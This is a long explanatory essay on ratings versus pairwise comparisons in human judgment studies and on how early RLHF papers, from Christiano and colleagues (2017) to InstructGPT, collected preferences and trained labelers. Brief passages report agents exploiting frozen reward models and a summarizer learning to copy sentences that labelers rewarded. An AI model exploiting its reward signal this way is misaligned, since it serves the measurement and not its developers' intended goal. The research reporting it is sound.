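
Search engine companies employ people to judge how relevant web pages are to a query. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees with experience of this work judged pages for 51 queries from the company's search logs. The pages for each query were the top five results from each of three search engines, about 12 different pages on average.

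The employees used three formats. The first was a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. In the second, they saw two pages side by side and had to pick one, with no ties allowed, but they could mark a page as Bad to remove it from further comparisons. The third was the same, but also let them say that they "definitely" preferred a page.

Carterette and colleagues converted the ratings into choices, so a page rated Good counted as preferred to one rated Fair. When one employee preferred a page, another agreed about 76 percent of the time if they had compared the pages directly, and about 66 percent of the time if the preference came from ratings. The 66 percent figure depends on how the researchers handled pages with the same rating. They settled these ties by a simulated coin toss, so two people agreed on half of them. If people would really have agreed on 70 percent of the tied pairs, agreement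 would still have been significantly higher for direct choices. If they would have agreed on more than 80 percent, agreement would have been higher for ratings. Agreement that high seems unlikely, since the tied pairs were presumably the hardest to tell apart and the employees agreed on only 76 percent of pairs overall.

When one employee said they "definitely" preferred a page, a second employee definitely preferred the same page no more than a quarter of the time, though the two usually agreed on which page was better. People seem to differ in what they count as a strong preference, as they do in what they count as a Good page.

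Choosing between two pages took a median of 2.9 seconds, and rating one page took 6.3 seconds. The page the employee had just preferred stayed on the screen, so she usually had only one new page to read. Carterette and colleagues checked whether this explained the difference, but a choice still took only 3.9 seconds when a page appeared for the first time.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue that ratings from people do not necessarily contain as much information as comparisons, even though ratings can be sorted into an order. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons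 and counted the errors in both groups.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
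| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The tagline and search tasks had no correct answers, so their "error" is the share of answers on which participants disagreed. Comparisons were faster and had less error on every task, although the difference for taglines was small. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number. On the city task, the numbers participants gave put two distances in the right order barely more often than chance.

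A shorter task can also yield less information. In the photograph task, the pairs did not connect all ten people, so even perfectly accurate answers could not have ranked all ten by age. Someone who needs the complete order would have to collect more comparisons.

### How much noise is too much?

A lower error rate per answer doesn't settle which format is better, because a comparison has only two possible answers and a score may have a hundred. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated the error that remains after combining many answers. Suppose people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of σ_c. The expected squared error for each item is then

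d × σ_c² / n.

With ten essays, 100 scores and noise of 2 points, the average squared error is 10 × 4 / 100 = 0.4, so a typical error is about 0.6 points. For comparisons, the squared error is also proportional to d × σ_o² / n, where σ_o is the noise in a comparison, but it is multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. If one essay is so much better than another that everyone prefers it, further comparisons of the two reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap.

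The number of items and the number of answers affect both errors in the same way, so collecting more data does not change which format is better. A later analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), states that comparisons have the smaller worst-case error when b × σ² < σ_c², where σ² is the variance of the noise in comparisons and b is the additional factor. Scores have the smaller error when a similar inequality holds in the other direction.

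These limits are too far apart to settle most real cases. With the constants in the 2014 paper, the theory guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when the noise in scores is at least nine times the noise in comparisons, and the threshold is higher if the items differ widely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

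The researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen participants from each group and repeated this 100 times. For distances between cities, where scores had been far noisier than comparisons, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks they analyzed this way, including spelling. A person who needs only the order may therefore do better with comparisons, even when scores estimate the values equally well.

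### Films after two weeks and games in two orders

None of these experiments asked the same person twice. Jones, Brun and Boyer at Nancy University did so in studies where over 200 people rated or compared films and television series. *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011) reports that comparisons were 20 percent more stable than ratings over a fifteen-day break. Users' ratings agreed with their comparisons in 92.5 percent of cases when they preferred one film to another, but in only 42.7 percent when they called the two equal.

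Jones and colleagues think a fixed scale causes part of this noise. In three minutes of comparing, some users sorted films into three levels and others into as many as nine, with a median of five. A user with three levels who has to use five stars may give 3 to one film and 4 to another that she likes equally. A user with nine levels has to give the same number of stars to some films she doesn't like equally. Participants found comparisons easier than ratings and liked them better, but felt that ratings gave them more control.

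The order in which people see things can also affect their ratings. In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2011) had 76 children aged eight to ten play versions of a game called Bug-Smasher on a floor of interactive tiles. The children rated how fun each version was from 0 to 10 on a drawing of a thermometer. After every two versions, they also said which had been more fun. In 35 of 105 pairs, they gave both versions the same rating, so the ratings didn't show which one they preferred.

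The children played each pair in both orders, and they tended to give higher ratings to whichever version they played second. Their direct choices showed no significant effect of order. In a second study, 36 adults reported on seven emotions after playing a computer game. Order significantly affected the ratings for fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, but none of the choices.

This is weaker evidence for comparisons than it first appears, because Yannakakis and Hallam did not test whether the effect on ratings was significantly larger than the effect on choices. For all seven emotions together, the measure of order effects was −0.09 for ratings and −0.11 for choices, and neither was significant. People also rated each game right after playing it but chose between the games after playing both, when they had just thought about each one.

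A review of such work, *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), recommends that HCI researchers replace ratings with rankings. It argues, among other things, that averaging ratings assumes the step from "moderately" to "fairly" is as large as the step from "fairly" to "extremely", and that both steps mean the same to everyone. The review accepts ratings when each person can see only one version of a system. Otherwise, it advises researchers who already have ratings to convert each person's ratings into a separate ranking.

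Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, had four annotators track the emotions of people in five videos with two tools. With one, the annotators continuously moved a dot to show how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. With the other, a relative method, they clicked only when the emotion changed, to show the direction of the change. They agreed with one another significantly more when they marked changes. However, the first tool also recorded them constantly and the second only when they noticed something, so part of the improvement could come from not having to pay constant attention to the dot.

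### The number of pairs

Comparing every item with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four items, 105 for fifteen and 499,500 for a thousand. In the search experiment, rating 15 pages at 6.3 seconds each would take about a minute and a half, whereas comparing all the pairs at 2.9 seconds each would take about five minutes.

People don't have to compare every pair. Carterette and colleagues found that when an employee preferred page A to B and B to C, she also preferred A to C more than 99 percent of the time. A program can therefore infer many of the answers, as it does when it sorts a list. These inferences and the "Bad" button reduced the number of comparisons for 15 pages to about 40, which would take nearly two minutes. To decide only which of two search engines was better, the researchers needed about as many comparisons as there were pages, because they chose the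 most useful pairs and stopped when the remaining ones couldn't change the result.

The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. Suppose people compare 50 essays from one school with each other, and 50 from another school with each other, but make only one comparison between the schools. Any mistake in that comparison shifts all 50 essays from one school relative to the other 50. Shah and colleagues show that this arrangement is much less accurate than comparing each essay with a few others in a well-connected network. Asking people to rank several items at once produces more pairs from the same reading. On the ranking screen that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, a labeler who ordered four replies supplied six comparisons.

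### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not show whether either item is good. If a chatbot gives two dangerous answers to a medical question, a labeler can pick the less dangerous one, and the data will look the same as if she had picked the better of two excellent answers. A single comparison also does not show how much better the chosen item is. A developer can estimate the difference from many comparisons of the same two items, but collectors of language-model data seldom ask about one pair that often.

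Feng et al. (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, try to recover the missing strength of preference by asking a different question. A labeler sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and states her preference only for that pair. If she finds A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, the gap between A and B is probably larger. They report promising results on standard RLHF tests, particularly on simulated control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters most. These results don't establish that the method works for long texts, where labelers would have to read four texts to answer one question.

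Comparisons can also be circular. Suppose a labeler judges three replies by accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever reply is better on at least two of them. The table shows how the replies rank on each criterion.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Reply B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Reply C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A person may prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A without making a mistake or changing her mind. No set of scores can represent these choices. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score, since each has one win and one loss. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* considers training a system directly on such choices, without scores. If training converges, the system learns the best strategy for a game in which two players each offer a reply and the preferred one wins. Here it would offer each reply a third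 of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Circular preferences seem to be uncommon, at least when people judge simple items within a few minutes. In one of the film experiments, fewer than half of the users produced any, and most of those who did produced only one or two. Most of these circles involved films that the user had called equal. A user might find A equal to B and B equal to C, yet prefer A to C, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

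### Reliable answers to a different question

People may also weigh attributes differently when they compare than when they rate. Mellers, Weber and colleagues, in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, studied people who judged apartments both by choosing between them and by rating their attractiveness. They explain reversals between the two by proposing that the attribute a person considers more important affects choices more than ratings. For example, someone who cares most about rent might choose a cheap apartment far from work over an expensive one nearby, and still rate the expensive one higher. If she did this every time, each format would be perfectly consistent, so a developer couldn't decide which one to trust from reliability alone.

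The wording of the comparison matters too. *Comparisons vs. Preferences* distinguishes asking which of two cups of coffee is sweeter from asking which one a person prefers. People should generally agree about which is sweeter, but their preferences depend on how sweet they like their coffee, so there may be no single true order of preference to find.

Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons may come from the way researchers analyze them. In education, examiners have compared pairs of students' essays and fitted a statistical model to the results to produce grades. Ian Jones, in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, quotes a 2018 claim by Benton and Gallacher that the "fancy statistics" explain much of the method's apparent advantage. They supported the claim by applying such statistics to ordinary marks from several examiners. An experiment that tests modeled comparisons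 against plain averages of ratings therefore changes both the type of judgment and the method of analysis.

Machine translation researchers improved ratings in a similar way. The annual Conference on Machine Translation used to evaluate systems mainly by asking people to rank several translations of the same sentence. In 2017 it adopted direct assessment, a method that Yvette Graham and colleagues had developed, for its official results. Each person scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. To adjust for differences in how people use the scale, researchers subtract each person's average score and divide by the standard deviation of that person's scores. A strict judge who gives 40, 50 and 60 and a generous one who gives 70, 80 and 90 both end up with −1, 0 and 1.

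This adjustment removes constant differences between judges without any comparisons. It would not correct for the teacher becoming more generous during the day, unless the researchers adjusted her morning and afternoon scores separately. It also assumes that the judges saw translations of similar quality. If the generous judge received better translations, the adjustment would hide that.

### Judging language-model replies

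Language models are a hard test for comparisons because their replies can be long and differ in many ways at once. The 2017 paper that popularized training neural networks on human preferences also tested comparisons against scores. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) described the trade-off between ratings and comparisons for texts and videos. A rating usually takes one click, whereas a comparison requires the labeler to keep two items in mind. Rating a climate-denial article as harmful may take no effort. Deciding which of two good explanations of climate change a language model should produce is harder, but the answer may be more informative.

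The paper proposes a model called SCoRa, which estimates one set of scores from both ratings and comparisons. It identifies a realistic setting in which using both works better than using either alone, particularly when the order of the best items matters. Ratings can place each item roughly on the scale, and comparisons can then separate the few near the top. This approach would also suit a developer who has thousands of replies, most of them plainly bad.

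Comparing two replies does not remove the differences between labelers. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, analyzed people's choices between language models' answers. When people picked a winner, they mostly agreed on which answer was stronger, but predictions of their choice from the conversation were right only about 66 percent of the time. People differed in what they valued and in how readily they named a winner, and each person's habits stayed much the same across unrelated comparisons. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 percent of these differences. When ties are allowed, a cautious labeler may therefore call many pairs equal that another would decide, much as strict and generous raters use a rating scale differently.

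### Choosing a format

Comparisons are better than ratings for ordering a modest number of similar items when nobody can say exactly what a rating of 6 means. This is common when training a reward model, since the developer mainly wants to know which of several replies to the same request is best. The case for comparisons is strongest when the items are short enough to read side by side.

Ratings are better than comparisons when the absolute level of quality matters. A developer deciding whether a medical chatbot is safe enough to release needs to know how many of its answers are harmful, which its win rate against an older chatbot doesn't measure. Ratings also suit very large collections, items that are hard to view together, and clearly defined qualities, such as the number of factual errors. If raters differ mainly in strictness, adjusting their scores may make comparisons unnecessary.

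A developer who isn't sure which format is more reliable can run the test that Shah and colleagues recommend, but most requests to a language model have no known answer to test against. She can still measure how often each labeler gives the same answer when asked again in each format. That would show which format gives more consistent answers, though not necessarily better ones.

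## Did the first papers on learning from human preferences use this research?

Writers on RLHF often trace it to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind. It describes training programs to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. As in interactive machine learning, people who can't write down a goal can still recognize good results, and the model improves while they judge. But this similarity doesn't show that the paper drew on the earlier research, since two groups can arrive at similar methods independently.

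### A few hours of judgments

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. Someone has to write the rule that gives the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for a robot that is supposed to clean a table or scramble an egg. A person could watch the robot and reward it herself, but such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

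Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge a small sample of the agent's behavior and trained a reward model on those judgments to score the rest. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. A program picked pairs of clips of the agent's behavior and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model learned from the judgments collected so far, and its updated predictions became the agent's reward.

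Most of the judges were contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They compared pairs of clips that lasted one to two seconds, and an average judgment took three to five seconds. For each pair, they chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". For one simulated robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which its center moved to the right, and use its height to break ties. Those who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes.

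The reward model scores every moment of a clip, adds up the scores, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which clip a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Suppose one clip's total is 10 points higher than the other's and the person presses the wrong key. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so training would change the model considerably to account for it. With the adjustment, the probability is about 1 in 20, and the mistake has little effect.

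| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, and an author for two tasks | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Matched or beat training on the game's score in some games, fell short in others |
| Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | The authors | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
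| Running on one leg | 800 | The authors | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | The authors | Stayed level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The results with human judges come from a single run per task, while the comparison results are averages of three or five runs. One contractor's unusual working schedule made one robot's progress irregular. On Atari, 5,500 human judgments often worked about as well as 3,300 from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human judgments were less effective because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their judgments on a narrow range of situations.

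People sometimes gave better guidance than the true reward. In the racing game, an agent that acts at random seldom passes a car, so it learns little from the score. Contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing another car, and the agent trained on their preferences learned more than an agent trained on the score.

The method worked because the reward model evaluated most of the agent's behavior in place of a person. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or two million clips of 25 steps each. If each clip were used in one pair, a person would need more than 800 hours to compare them all at three seconds a pair. Comparing 5,500 pairs at the same speed takes less than five hours.

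Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of judgments further would gain them little. An interface that halved the number would have saved $18 per run, so the labor-saving methods of interactive machine learning would have been of little use to them.

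The backflip experiment comes closest to interactive machine learning. The authors wanted the backflip themselves, gave all the judgments in under an hour, and saw clips from an agent that was improving as they worked. Contractors in other experiments worked toward someone else's goal, and several of them might judge clips from the same run. But even in the backflip experiment, nobody could trace a change in the agent's behavior to a particular judgment, so in Amershi and colleagues' terms the updates were rapid but not focused.

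### What happened when they removed a part

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of their design at a time. The simulated judge supplied the answers in these tests.

One part was the method for choosing which clips to compare. The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the judgments, and had all three predict the answer for about ten times as many pairs as they needed. They then sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give these probabilities that she will prefer the first clip:

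| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| Pair B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pair C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The program would send pair A. Any answer about that pair would contradict at least one model's prediction. The models all predict that the two clips in pair B are about equally good, so an answer about B would probably change them little. Uncertainty sampling, applied to the averages, would treat A and B alike.

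Christiano and colleagues asked for judgments on the pairs about which their models disagreed most, and on some tasks this produced worse agents than choosing pairs at random. CueFlik's designers had also found no significant benefit from active learning, and they suspected that people struggle with borderline images. That can't explain the 2017 result, because the simulated judge never made a mistake. Perhaps the models disagreed most about unusual behavior, so fewer judgments went to ordinary situations. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation and say that, ideally, they would choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu had chosen voicemail messages to label in much the same way ten years earlier, but the 2017 paper credits the idea to work on reinforcement learning.

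*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up study on nine games by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, dropped the method of asking people about cases where the models disagreed. They found that the method was no better than asking at random and slowed down the training of the reward model.

The timing of the judgments mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. An agent reaches new situations as it improves, and a reward model trained only on early clips has to extrapolate to them.

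Ibarz and colleagues showed that even a reward model from a successful run could fail in this way. They froze such models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning, because they found behavior that the frozen model scored highly and the game did not. When people kept judging, they could mark this behavior as bad as soon as it became common. Crayons users similarly painted over mistakes that they could discover only by looking at the current classifier's output. These results are good evidence for the central idea of interactive machine learning, although neither paper cites Crayons.

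Christiano and colleagues write that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they report this only as their experience. Their ablation testing comparisons against scores is not evidence for it, because the scores came from a simulated judge, which supplied each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons still worked much better on robot control, probably because rewards there vary so much in size that a model has trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

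Christiano and colleagues did study their judges when they chose the length of the clips. With very short clips, people needed some time just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. The reward model learned more per judgment from longer clips, but less per frame.

### What the papers cite

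The 2017 paper cites some HCI research, but its list of about 45 references does not include Crayons, CueFlik, Wekinator or *Power to the People*. It does include Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Secretan and colleagues presented in 2008 at the leading HCI conference, where CueFlik appeared the same year. The paper also cites a 2010 animation tool by Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, a 2006 design system by Machwe and Parmee, and three works by Knox, two of them with Stone. One of the papers by Knox and Stone appeared at a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

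The papers that followed cite even less of this research, with one exception. Ibarz and colleagues cite Knox and Stone but none of the interactive systems. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They mention a "long history" of learning reward models from people through interaction, but the only examples they cite for it date from 2017 and 2018. They also cite work on choosing batches of items to label, all of it from machine learning.

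*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its reward model to learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that orders search results by relevance. Some of that work trained models on explicit judgments, and some on which results people clicked. It did use people's reactions to a computer's output, but it collected them through search engines rather than tools that let people train a model on purpose.

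The exception is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda for training agents to do what their users intend. It claims that people are generally poor at training agents by giving out rewards directly, and cites Thomaz and Breazeal's research on how people teach machines as support. People often reward steps toward a goal, and their rewards depend on what the agent is currently doing. The paper argues, partly from this finding, that people should judge outcomes and leave the agent to work out which actions led to them. Of all the citations in these papers, this one comes closest to using a result about human teachers.

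Their plan also calls for the agent to share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback, perhaps by estimating its own uncertainty. The idea is familiar from Horvitz's work on mixed initiative, but they do not cite him.

These five reference lists are not independent pieces of evidence, because many of the same people wrote the papers. Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and Leike worked on the 2017 paper and both 2018 papers. If the group didn't know about CueFlik in 2017, its later papers would probably have left it out as well.

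### Picbreeder and the animation tool

Picbreeder uses interactive evolution, in which a person breeds designs by choosing the ones she likes. The program shows a set of pictures, she picks one or more, and it shows slightly altered copies as the next generation for her to choose from. Someone who starts with random shapes may notice one that looks a little like a butterfly and, after many generations, end up with a butterfly she never planned. Users could also publish their pictures for others to continue breeding.

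In Picbreeder, as in the 2017 method, people recognize what they like and choose among alternatives without giving scores. But interactive evolution in its basic form has no model of the person's taste. Each choice only determines which pictures have descendants, so the person has to judge every generation. That works for a few dozen generations of pictures, but not for two million clips. Machwe and Parmee's 2006 paper describes adding machine learning to an interactive evolutionary design system, a step toward a program that learns from the designer's choices.

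Brochu's tool is more closely related. Software can generate animated smoke from numerical settings, but the settings are hard to understand, much like those of the sound programs that musicians controlled with Wekinator. The tool showed an animator several versions of an animation and asked for her preferences, so she only had to recognize when the smoke looked right. It used her answers to estimate how much she would like other settings and to choose which versions to show next.

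Like Christiano and colleagues, Brochu's team asked people to judge moving images, learned a model of their preferences, and used it to search for something better. The main differences are in scale. The animation tool searched for good values of a limited number of settings, and its user stopped when she found an animation she liked. The 2017 method trained a neural network to act well at every moment of a game, using a reward model that had to score situations nobody had seen.

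But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Christiano and colleagues mention Picbreeder, Brochu's tool, and Machwe and Parmee's system in a single clause, together with a 2016 project that bred behaviors for a Super Mario character. The clause describes them all as "optimizing using human preferences in settings other than reinforcement learning". The rest of the paper does not discuss them or cite them as a basis for any design choice.

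### Knox and Thomaz

Ideas can also pass between fields through people. Knox is the clearest link, since he co-wrote *Power to the People* and Christiano and colleagues cite his research on training agents with human rewards. His method, TAMER, learns to predict how much a trainer will approve of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If a person rewards a simulated car whenever it steers toward the exit, TAMER learns to choose the actions she would approve of at that moment. It doesn't work out which early turns will help later, so the trainer has to consider that when she gives rewards.

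Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER also learned a reward function from a person, but in much simpler settings where the agent could learn the desired behavior quickly. They treat it as earlier work that their method surpassed. The work by Knox that they cite is about agents, so they could have read him closely without encountering the research on end users that he helped summarize in 2014.

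Thomaz is a second link. In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues cite her study with Breazeal and a paper she co-wrote on combining human feedback with reinforcement learning. They do not cite her work with other researchers on teaching the robot Simon to ask questions.

In their acknowledgments, Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading drafts. None of the nine wrote any of the studies of interactive machine learning discussed in earlier sections. Two of them, Piot and Pietquin, had co-written a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores, which Christiano and colleagues cite.

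### The methods they say they followed

Christiano and colleagues are more specific about their sources, writing that their method takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's agents learned a reward function from people's preferences, but the tasks were small, the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, and people compared whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

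"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) adapted its method of asking for feedback from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), who also used comparisons between segments of behavior. Wilson's "human" answers came from a statistical model, while the 2017 experiments showed that the approach worked with real people. The 2017 paper selected clips on which its reward predictors disagreed, which resembles a 2014 method that Daniel and colleagues used with robots.

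These papers all belong to machine learning and robotics, where the approach they share originated. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), Akrour's group and a group led by Cheng independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Both wanted agents to learn from judgments of which behavior is better, without numerical rewards. The survey places RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and HCI, but this describes RLHF's subject matter better than its origins.

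The preference for comparisons over ratings seems to have come from the researchers' own experiments. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as they got used to the model's changing output. HCI researchers had studied the unreliability of ratings for years, but Ziegler and colleagues cite none of those studies and attribute their choice to the problems they ran into.

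### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that an author knew of a work when she finished the paper, but not that she knew of it when she designed the method. Authors often write the related work section last and add references that reviewers or colleagues suggest. Picbreeder's place in the 2017 list is therefore weak evidence that it contributed anything. The statement that the method follows Akrour's basic approach is much stronger evidence, because the authors say what they took and how they changed it.

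A missing citation is even weaker evidence about influence. Conference papers have page limits, and researchers seldom cite ideas they consider common knowledge. An engineer who has seen a demonstration of a program that learns from its user's corrections may build something similar years later without remembering where the idea came from. Influence can also be indirect. Akrour or Wilson may have taken ideas from interactive systems, and Christiano and colleagues would then have inherited those ideas without citing their source.

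The answer also depends on what counts as interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues include Knox's and Thomaz's research on teaching agents and robots, and by that definition the first papers used a little of the field's research. If the term covers only tools that let end users train classifiers or instruments, the papers show no sign of having used any.

### Without the HCI research

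Christiano and colleagues would probably have written much the same paper if nobody had built Crayons, CueFlik or Wekinator. Two groups had already reached the basic approach independently, and the formula for comparisons came from statistics. Christiano and colleagues found by experiment that people had to keep giving judgments throughout training. They also needed neural networks that could play Atari games from the screen, which did not exist when most of the HCI systems appeared.

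Removing Knox's and Thomaz's work would have made slightly more difference. The 2017 paper would have lost one of its comparisons, and the 2018 agenda would have lost some of its support for having people judge outcomes. But that argument would still have had support, because Leike and colleagues also cite a 2017 machine-learning paper by MacGlashan and colleagues for the same weakness in human rewards.

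Ibarz and colleagues found this weakness in their own data. They hoped that people would guide agents through games that require a lot of exploration. Their judge did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behavior. Thomaz and Breazeal had also seen people use rewards as advice, but Ibarz and colleagues cite MacGlashan for the problem. They addressed the problem by having people demonstrate how to play.

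## How are human judgments collected to train language models?

Christiano and colleagues could explain most of their tasks to contractors in a sentence or two, and each clip took only seconds to judge. A labeler who compares summaries has to read the article first and know what the researchers count as a good summary. OpenAI's first attempt to train language models with human judgments had trouble with the second requirement.

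### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues collected their judgments through Scale AI, a company that supplies people to label data. A labeler read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. The researchers offered four options to learn more from each passage a labeler read. They wrote only a few lines of instructions, but included about 100 comparisons they had made themselves as examples.

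The labelers worked while the language model was training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, so they needed answers quickly. Scale mixed in questions with known answers and removed freelancers who did badly on them, but by then some of their labels could already have influenced the reward model.

About 5,000 judgments were enough to make continuations more cheerful or more descriptive. For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 judgments, and the model learned to copy whole sentences. It did so 71 percent of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time with news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles.

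The labelers had some reason to favor copying. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of articles from each model. The copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers also suspected that some labelers worked faster by using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They concluded that the labelers' idea of quality differed from their own.

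### Training the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, stopped collecting comparisons live. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers first compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements and drafted instructions. They then gave new labelers paid training, sometimes showing them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally made video calls to discuss disagreements. They fired the labelers who performed worst.

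Before seeing the original post, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. They then compared two summaries, rating on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. Other labelers also answered between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions, so the researchers could measure agreement.

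On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. The labelers' agreement was high partly because the researchers had selected and trained them for it. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement with one another rose to about 95 percent, so agreement can reflect shared conventions as well as the quality of the summaries.

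Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Excluding the labelers who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model.

They also checked for labeler drift, a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers apply. Most batches included comparisons between summaries written by people and summaries from the same early model, so a change in labelers' preference between the two would probably mean that their standards had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant, but this check can miss a shift that affects both kinds of summary equally. For example, if labelers had become stricter about accuracy and both kinds contained the same number of errors, the preference might not have changed.

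### Forty contractors and up to nine replies

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, extended the method to almost any request. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. They chose people who agreed with them roughly 75 percent of the time or more on which texts were sensitive and which replies were better, and who could write careful answers to delicate requests.

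A contractor first rated each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. She then ranked the four to nine replies to the request, with ties allowed. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons, and each reply appears in eight of them. When the researchers treated these overlapping comparisons as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned accidents of the training data. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons for a request together.

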